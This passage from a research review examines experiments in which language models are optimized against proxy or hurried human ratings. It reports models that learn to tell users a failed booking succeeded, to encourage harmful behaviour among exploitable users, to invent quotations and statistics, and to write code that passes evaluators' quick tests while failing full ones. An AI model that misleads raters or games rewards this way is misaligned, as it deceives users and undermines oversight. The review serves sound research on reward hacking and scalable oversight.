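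Khalaf and colleagues ran a controlled test in which a language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the true score equal to the proxy score for most responses, but made it fall as the proxy score rose among the top-scoring ones. When the decline affected only the top 5%, tuned hedging achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50. Because the researchers built in the decline, the test shows that hedging works if fast ratings fail in this way, but not whether they do.

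Khalaf and colleagues then used a gold model trained on human preferences and proxies with 44 million parameters. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, the best λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. Where the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no optimization.

Khattar and colleagues found that softer selection helped their robots only modestly. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of error and from 44.5% to 45.8% under position errors. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

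Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) avoid HedgeTune's need for true scores by penalizing unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the numbers that the reward model computes on the way to a score, called its internal features. The network predicts these features poorly for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's reward. The next table gives the percentage of correct final answers at the best n and at n = 512. "Caution alone" ignores the reward and picks the answer with the smallest prediction error.

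| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

This experiment scores answers by whether they are correct, which is better evidence than a larger model's opinion. The reward model ranked one long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and applying caution moved it to 996th. The network had trained only on GSM8K problems. On the two harder tests, Yu and colleagues got better results by ignoring the reward model.

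Caution requires prompts, unlabeled typical answers and access to the reward model's internal features. Yu and colleagues also compared penalty strengths by checking which gave the most correct answers, and developers without an answer key would have to guess which strength works best. The method can't be applied directly to human raters because nobody can read their internal features. Developers could apply it to a reward model fitted to people's ratings, but it would also penalize excellent answers that are unusual, and it would probably miss misleading answers written in a familiar style.

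### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Some studies replace the reward model with a language model instructed to play a human rater. This is closer to a fast rater because the simulated person can have a limited view of what happened.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on the positive and negative reactions of simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book things such as flights, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. As with the robot hand in front of the camera, the evaluator couldn't see the evidence of failure.

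Before this training, the model almost never misbehaved in most settings. It explored only by random sampling, yet it learned harmful behavior within a few training rounds. This supports the idea that training can reach rare outputs through small steps that each earn slightly better ratings.

In a setting that resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving other users appropriate advice. Random checks could miss this, since a sample of 50 conversations would include none of these users 36% of the time. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

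The remedies they tried were only partly effective. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chat model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance which of them would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. Paid annotators may be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer.

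### Simulated customers and a check with people

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, the models wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. GPT-4o-mini played the customers as characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Twenty customers chose between two pitches, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

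The next table shows how often the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's, and how often GPT-4o flagged pitches as misrepresenting the product.

| Model and training | Choices won after training | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
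| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases but remained rare. The largest relative rise, 57%, amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024 and occurred in a model that hardly improved at selling. El and Zou summarize the Llama results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

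Results from the other tasks varied more. In social media posts, the share containing figures absent from the source article rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen trained on choices and comments, but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama trained the same way. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, but invented figures in election speeches did not increase on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behavior became slightly less common.

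El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the pitch from Llama trained on choices and comments in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. If every comparison were independent, a result this far from 50% would be very unlikely by chance. But only 38 people took part, each judging about 25 products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests.

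This check shows that optimizing against simulated fast raters can also produce pitches that real ones prefer. It doesn't show that people were misled, because nobody asked them again after they had compared the pitches with the product descriptions. The share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o flagged rose by only 0.3 percentage points after this training, so false claims probably explain little of the preference. Most of the gain may have come from more appealing pitches.

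### How a small model differs from a hurried person

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. As an example of the second gap, they describe people choosing options that only appear to match their intent, and they cite the robot hand. OpenAI sets the same issue aside in its post on Goodhart's law.

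The ways a small model's judgments differ from a large one's may be nothing like the ways a person's quick judgments differ from their considered ones. In the riddle, the small proxy scored a tornado above a sponge, a mistake few people would make even in a few seconds. But a person might accept a fluent medical claim that would take an hour to check. If the gold model also gave that claim a high score, the experiment would record a success. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated, so the experiment would miss errors that the proxy and gold model share.

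Human raters can also change how they judge during an experiment. Someone who has seen the same trick twenty times may stop rewarding it, while a fixed reward model keeps giving it the same score.

Simulated curves are therefore good evidence that learned raters often misjudge the outputs they score highest, but weak evidence about where people's slow ratings would peak. Finding that peak would require human ratings collected along the same kind of curve. A closer simulation, which none of these experiments ran, would have one strong model rate each answer twice, first at a glance and then after research with a search engine, and would optimize against the quick ratings.

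## The disputed experiment on RLHF and time-limited evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about fast raters directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people quickly judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF on reading comprehension and programming tasks, and compared these verdicts with reliable labels. They concluded that RLHF had made wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right. The ICLR machine-learning conference published the paper in 2025, and it is still the most direct test available. In December 2025, other researchers reported that the model in the reading task rarely had enough information to find the right answer.

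### Two tasks with careful labels

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question originally had four options, and groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

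The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test. People working without a time limit had written these tests, an average of 34 per problem. In both tasks, therefore, the correctness labels came from slow human work.

The fast raters for the reading task were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming task used 10 students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read in full. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. No rater knew which model had produced an output or judged the same question twice.

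Wen and colleagues tried to ensure that evaluators worked carefully. They started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in practice rounds, including readers who simply agreed with the model. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

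### Three stand-ins for human approval

Both starting models had 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate good answers. Wen and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning against three reward signals:

- **Task-specific reading reward.** A reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, from 8,525 examples. An earlier study of debate had collected these verdicts without a time limit.
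- **General reading reward.** A reward model learned from 38,716 users' votes on Arena.
- **Programming reward.** There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team watched how evaluators worked in a pilot. They wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward matched hurried evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched one another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A program that exploited this reward was therefore likely to exploit people's habits as well as any quirk of the learned model.

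### Approval rose and agreement fell

All three kinds of training raised approval but barely changed correctness. The next table shows how often the evaluators' verdicts matched the careful labels and how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues calculated the second figure only from questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

| Reward signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts matching the labels | Wrong outputs approved |
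|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 57.1%, then 41.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 59.2%, then 51.8% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 68.7%, then 54.3% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance. Even before any RLHF, they matched the labels less than 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Roughly a third of the original model's programs were correct, so rejecting every program would have been right about two-thirds of the time, and the programmers did only a little better than that. The experiment therefore shows weak agreement getting weaker. It did not start from the high correlations that make fast ratings look safe to optimize.

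Some of the agreement was lost because people approved a smaller share of the correct answers. If a share c of answers is correct and people approve a share T of those, their approval rate minus their error rate is 2cT − c. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so the difference fell by 9.6 points. About half the answers were correct both before and after, so T must have fallen by about 10 points. With the general reward, the same calculation shows that T rose by about 2 points, so nearly all of the added errors were approvals of wrong answers.

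Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. All three increases were statistically significant, but the programming result only barely (p = 0.049), because that task had ten evaluators.

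Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, training did not reward good explanations, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched actual correctness more closely. This supports the view that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had taught the models to persuade.

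The experiment is evidence that fast and slow judgments diverged under optimization. It compares only two points, before and after training, so it can't show whether correctness first rose and then fell.

### How wrong answers persuaded people

Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The original model gave a vague defense of the wrong option. The trained model defended the same option with an invented quotation full of figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. An evaluator cited these statistics as the reason for agreeing. The original model also sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and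 their logical errors were harder to spot.

In the programming task, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

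The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic tested the programs instead. Many evaluators began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, a familiar mistake that the trained model made less often.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs by reading the model's internal activations, but on their RLHF-trained model this was not much better than guessing. The same method had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them when it encountered a trigger.

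### What the training code revealed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll critique the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which ICLR accepted for its 2026 blog track. They agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They object to this particular experiment, which they had originally hoped to build on.

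While repeating the reading experiment, the critics noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. The critics then went through the code and found two problems.

The reward models never received the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper never discusses the story's omission.

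The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story because the code limited its prompt to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples did not. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, but it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

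These figures leave very little room for learning. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the text is sufficient and guesses otherwise. With 86.4% of stories insufficient, its accuracy would be

0.136 + 0.864/2 = 0.568, or about 57%.

The original model started at about 52% accuracy. Training could have added only about five points, apart from any gains from clues in the wording of the options. A small gain from training on true correctness is therefore unsurprising, though the same limit did not apply to gains in persuasion.

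The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might lead a model to write dense code, which is harder for people to read. Chandna and colleagues suspected that these limits contributed to the result, but would have been somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

### Running the reading task with full stories

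Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. The original model, Llama 2, can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1, which can process 128,000. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to shortening the stories and not showing them to the reward model.

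| Run | Information about the story | Model and prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened; none for the reward model | Llama 2, original prompts | About 52%, then about 50% |
| All changes | Full story for both | Llama 3.1, new prompts | 49%, then 72% |
| Missing information restored | Shortened; none for the reward model | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Little better than guessing |

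With all the changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, and the trained model stopped favoring one letter. The model and prompts were the same in the last two rows, so the difference between them shows how much the story mattered.

The run in the last row restored both problems but showed no reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as a rising reward with falling accuracy. This conflicts with their claim that the two problems entirely explain the reward hacking in the original experiment. The older model or the original prompts must also have played a part. Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately, and they argue that the original result is fragile whichever was responsible.

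Their definition is also narrower than Wen and colleagues' claim that approval rose while correctness hardly changed. A model whose accuracy stays near 50% could still learn to argue more convincingly, and only human raters could have shown whether this one did.

The new prompts also told the model that a checker would mark which of its quotations matched the story, and told the reward model not to trust the others. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original model had persuaded people. The rerun therefore restored missing information and also made inventing quotations less rewarding, but it did not separate the effects of these two changes.

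Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and used no human raters. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the team could do only one at a time. They expect the other reading setting to have the same problem because its reward model never received the story either, but they didn't test it.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They described the work as a "model organism", a system researchers build with a problem so they can study it. They still considered the deception of people unintended, because they had not prompted the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that a reward with exploitable flaws doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional.

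They also defended the setup as realistic. They argued that human raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, so withholding the article from the reward model simulates that limit, as in earlier studies where judges had less information than the debaters. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies without the computing power of the leading laboratories may have to do the same.

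The argument about hurried raters has some force, since someone with three minutes for a fifteen-minute passage has to take much of an argument on trust. But the evaluators in this experiment could at least search the passage for a quotation, and the reward model couldn't. According to Chandna and colleagues, judges without the full story in the earlier debate studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The reply is weaker on the shortened stories, because a rater's lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer.

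Describing the experiment as a model organism also changes what it is evidence for. The paper presented its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasted it with studies that used rewards designed to be exploited. If the missing information was intentional, the results show what RLHF can do under conditions chosen to make correctness hard to reward, but not that ordinary training meets those conditions.

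### How much of the result remains

The critique doesn't undermine the human judgments. People approved of more wrong answers after the models were trained, even though they were trying to be accurate and had money at stake. The models had learned from automatic rewards, not from these evaluators, so the persuasion also carried over from a proxy to real people, which experiments with gold models can't show.

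In the reading task, the critique changes the explanation. When a model can't tell which of two options is right, about half of its answers will be right whatever it does, and its approval rate is

½ · (approval of right answers) + ½ · (approval of wrong answers).

The model could raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. Shortening the stories had therefore removed the good outputs that might have outscored the misleading ones, so the experiment's design almost guaranteed the conditions for a breakdown. The result is fairly strong evidence about models that can't learn the truth and raters who can't check it.

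Such situations also occur outside the experiment. A user may ask about a document the model never received, or a rater may have to judge a medical claim without time to look it up. But developers normally try to give models the information they need, and many questions have answers that the model knows and the rater can verify. Nobody has measured what share of ordinary RLHF training resembles the shortened stories, so the sizes of the reading effects are a poor guide to the usual effects of RLHF.

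The programming result has held up better. Its reward was close to the evaluators' own method, most problem descriptions were complete, and nobody has reported a rerun in which the effect disappears. The effect also has a simple explanation, which is that training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, so evaluators who relied on easy tests became easier to fool. Still, the result rests on ten evaluators and one small model, and the researchers wrote the reward rule themselves rather than learning it from human ratings.

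The successful rerun also leaves open whether RLHF with full information makes errors more persuasive. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. The share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from about 24% to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but they would be more likely to approve an answer when it was wrong.

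### Later studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with human raters and the problems fixed. The closest later work concerns models that describe images and answer questions about them. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 65 volunteers 20 seconds to judge whether a statement matched a picture, with five people judging each item. The researchers called an error obvious if at least 80% of people judged it correctly, and elusive if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but typically needed more than 12 seconds.

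They then trained models with a reward for correct answers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 53% to 81% on items with obvious errors and from 33% to 57% on items with elusive ones. Training removed 58% of the mistakes on the obvious items but only 36% on the elusive items, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were the kind people miss. Pang and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone can make a model more capable and its errors harder to detect.

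This route to convincing errors differs from the one Wen and colleagues proposed, because the reward didn't depend on anyone's approval. It doesn't explain their results well, since correctness in their experiment hardly improved. But it means that a rise in approved errors doesn't by itself prove that a model has learned to exploit its raters.

Pang and colleagues also tried penalizing mistakes more heavily on items that people often misjudged. Accuracy on the elusive items rose to 65%. In a small blinded test with ten participants and 100 erroneous descriptions per model, people caught 70% of the untrained model's errors and a higher share of the errors from the model trained with this penalty. The penalty requires human accuracy data for the training questions.

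*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several sets of questions, including a simulated marketplace. After training, more than 80% of answers received the highest rating from evaluators. In the marketplace, the model made more unverified claims and used more paltering (true but misleading statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but the comparison didn't measure whether evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

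## Other experiments in which people judged optimized material

Wen and colleagues tested each model only before and after training. In an earlier experiment, people judged summaries at many levels of optimization. Other researchers gave judges more time, showed them the consequences or added an opposing advocate. None of these researchers trained a system on hurried people's ratings and then collected slow judgments from the same people, so each experiment tests only part of the claim about fast raters.

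### Summaries at increasing levels of optimization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF with paid labelers to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. By varying the KL penalty, they produced a series of models optimized to different degrees against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own summaries.

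Labelers judged the summaries better after light optimization. With more optimization, their preference for the summaries fell, and the reward model's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with their choices. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with a gold model in place of people.

The early gains were substantial. Labelers preferred the final 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the posters themselves about 70% of the time, or about 65% after an adjustment for length. That model's KL divergence from its starting point was 14, compared with 250 for an over-optimized model whose samples the researchers also published. The over-optimized model turned a post about a broken refrigerator into a garbled complaint that began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp". All eight published samples end with a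 similar plea but still convey the rough gist of the posts.

A separate test suggests that the pleas came from a bias in the reward model. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. Anyone could reject the garbled summaries at a glance, so this curve shows people catching a reward model's mistakes and is only weak evidence about the mistakes people make themselves.

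The labelers weren't hurried, either. They went through paid training, received regular feedback and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each one seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities.

Stiennon and colleagues took this much care because labelers in an earlier project had rated the model's summaries highly, while the researchers thought them fairly poor. The labelers preferred summaries that copied from the source, and the model copied heavily. That failure is closer to the claim about fast raters, because the people themselves overrated what the system learned to produce. With the new procedure, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. On comparisons they had discussed, researchers agreed with one another about 95%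 of the time.

The study also measured agreement on summaries from models before and after optimization. The next table shows how often various judges chose the same summary as a labeler when both summaries came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model. ROUGE is an automatic score based on overlap with a reference summary.

| Compared with a labeler | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
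|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7 billion parameters) | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Agreement fell in every row even though the optimized summaries were better, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's "benign" case. This is probably because two summaries from the improved model differ less in quality, which makes it harder for everyone to choose between them. The figure for pairs of labelers after training is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5.9 points. ROUGE failed more seriously. When the researchers optimized it directly with best-of-n, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

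### Altered images and viewing time

An experiment on vision isolates the effect of a very short look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs so that image classifiers would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. Such small changes often fool classifiers other than those used to design them, and the researchers tested whether they also fool people.

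The researchers optimized each alteration against ten classifiers at once, after adding a processing step that imitates how the human eye blurs images. The alterations were visible but limited to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button to choose between two categories.

An altered image might be harder to recognize just because it is noisier. To control for this, the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its overall statistics almost identical but broke its match with the image. The next table shows how many people were less accurate on the altered images than on each comparison set.

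| Images | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than on flipped alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Averaged over all trials, the difference from the flipped alterations was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another test, neither answer was right. For example, the researchers might show people an image of an airplane, altered so that a classifier would label it a dog, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the category that the alteration favored more than half the time in all three groups.

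This experiment is useful here because of its control. The search, which never used human responses, found alterations that misled people more than equally large alterations without the right structure. Testing human vision only on clean or randomly degraded photographs would have underestimated how often people could be wrong.

There is much less evidence about longer viewing. Elsayed and colleagues kept the alterations small enough that, in their judgment, people without a time limit would generally still see the original animal or vegetable. They emailed 13 participants afterward to check one altered spider image, which people often mistook for a snake in the brief display, but they did not run a full second experiment without the time limit.

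They give two explanations for why a longer look might help. Slower visual processing, in which later stages of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, may make people more resistant. Alternatively, people may still be vulnerable when they look longer, but alterations designed on classifiers that lack such feedback may not work on them. If so, a better search might find alterations that fool people however long they look. The researchers showed one altered cat photograph, from outside the experiment, that looked like a dog even on long viewing, but they had picked a photograph that already resembled a dog.

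A fifteenth of a second is also far less time than people get to rate a chatbot's answer. The experiment shows that optimizing against a machine can uncover human errors, but it doesn't show that equally effective tricks exist for text that someone has two minutes to read.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Taking more time doesn't help a rater who lacks the necessary information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, which the shopper couldn't see. Shoppers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 at the end of the conversation (the fast judgment) and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement (the slower judgment).

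The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. They trained another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A larger language model simulated the shoppers and generated all the training feedback, with 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice.

The two kinds of feedback reward different things. Write m for the chatbot's message, a for what the shopper then does, s for the products' real features and U(s, a) for how well the shopper ends up. A rating given at once depends on what the shopper believes:

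immediate value = Σ b(s | m) · U(s, a),

where b(s | m) is the probability the shopper assigns to s after reading the message. A rating given afterward depends on the features themselves:

hindsight value = Σ p(s) · U(s, a),

where p(s) does not depend on the message. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution raises the immediate value by changing b. It can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the shopper buys, which usually makes things worse. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate for this to work, as long as the chatbot's message can't influence them.

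In simulation, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the shoppers' results got worse. The researchers then recruited 200 people, 100 for each trained chatbot. They scored utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. They based the regret rate on whether buyers chose to return the product.

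| Training feedback | Rating after the conversation | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had all bought nothing, although the two chatbots look equally good in the first column. The correlation between each person's immediate rating and their utility was statistically significant for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but not for the other (p = 0.47). With 100 people in each group, those values imply correlations of about 0.34 and no more than about 0.07, so the immediate ratings carried almost no information about the advice of the chatbot trained on them.

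This is some of the clearest evidence that fast ratings by real people can stay high while results are bad, but it has two important gaps. Liang and colleagues didn't have people use the untrained chatbot, so only the simulation shows results getting worse during training. The shoppers also depended entirely on the chatbot for the hidden features, whereas many real shoppers could look them up. *Machine Bullshit* found similar behavior in a simulated marketplace, so it adds little evidence about shoppers who can check for themselves.

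Research proposals raise the same problem over a longer period, because reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts in language processing reviewed proposals by other experts and by an AI system. They spent about half an hour on each review without knowing who had written the proposal, and rated the AI ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, chosen at random within their preferred topics. Each project took 103 hours on average and ended in a short paper, which new reviewers scored.

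The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the work.

| Measure | Human ideas (19) | AI ideas (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, then 4.90 | 5.78, then 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, then 4.48 | 5.65, then 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, then 4.78 | 6.00, then 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, then 3.97 | 5.38, then 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower average scores, although this difference is not statistically significant when each idea is treated as one data point.

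Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and scored it accordingly. Afterward they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and how much computing the methods needed. A proposal can also get credit for an expensive study before anyone has to run it. One AI idea earned high marks for excitement partly because it called for recruiting native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

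Chance may explain part of the 1.9-point drop. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the full earlier study averaged about 5.5. A group that starts unusually high tends to score lower when rated again, but this could account for at most about half a point of the drop.

The AI system generated 4,000 ideas for each of seven topics, of which only about 200 per topic were distinct. A language model then ranked these, and the researchers took the top 4 to 11 per topic, or roughly the best 2% to 6%. This involved almost no selection for what the expert reviewers liked, because the model agreed with their scores only 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second set, one of the researchers picked the best ideas by hand. Reviewers gave these an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the model's picks, so selection by one expert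 did raise other experts' scores.

Another reason the study is only a partial test is that expert reviews of plans were a poor guide to results even before any optimization, so there was no high agreement to break down. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas that could easily be chance. The study does show that reviewers overrated the AI proposals more than the human ones.

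A proper test would select ideas by reviewers' scores at several values of n and carry out some from each. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researchers' time for just 43 projects came to about $114,000.

### One advocate or two

Waiting for outcomes is slow and often impossible, so researchers have also tried changing how raters receive information. In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a person chooses between the answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

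The questions came from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The researchers kept only questions on which the dataset's untimed readers were unanimous. Only the models could read the story. The judges could see which quotations a program had matched to the story and were told to trust only those. To make the models more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n, in which another language model picked, from up to 16 arguments, the one it predicted the judge would like best.

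| Judges | Question only | One advocate | Two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Even a single advocate helped people, unsurprisingly, since half of all advocates were telling the truth and could produce checked quotations. In consultancy, people made most of their mistakes when the advocate defended the wrong answer, typically because they failed to draw out the quotations that would have shown it was wrong.

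The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were, using different models and different amounts of selection. As persuasiveness increased, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A short calculation explains how this is possible. Let A be the share of judges who accept a right answer from a single advocate and B the share who accept a wrong one. Half the answers are right, so approval is the average of A and B, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, and

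accuracy = ½ + (A − B)/2.

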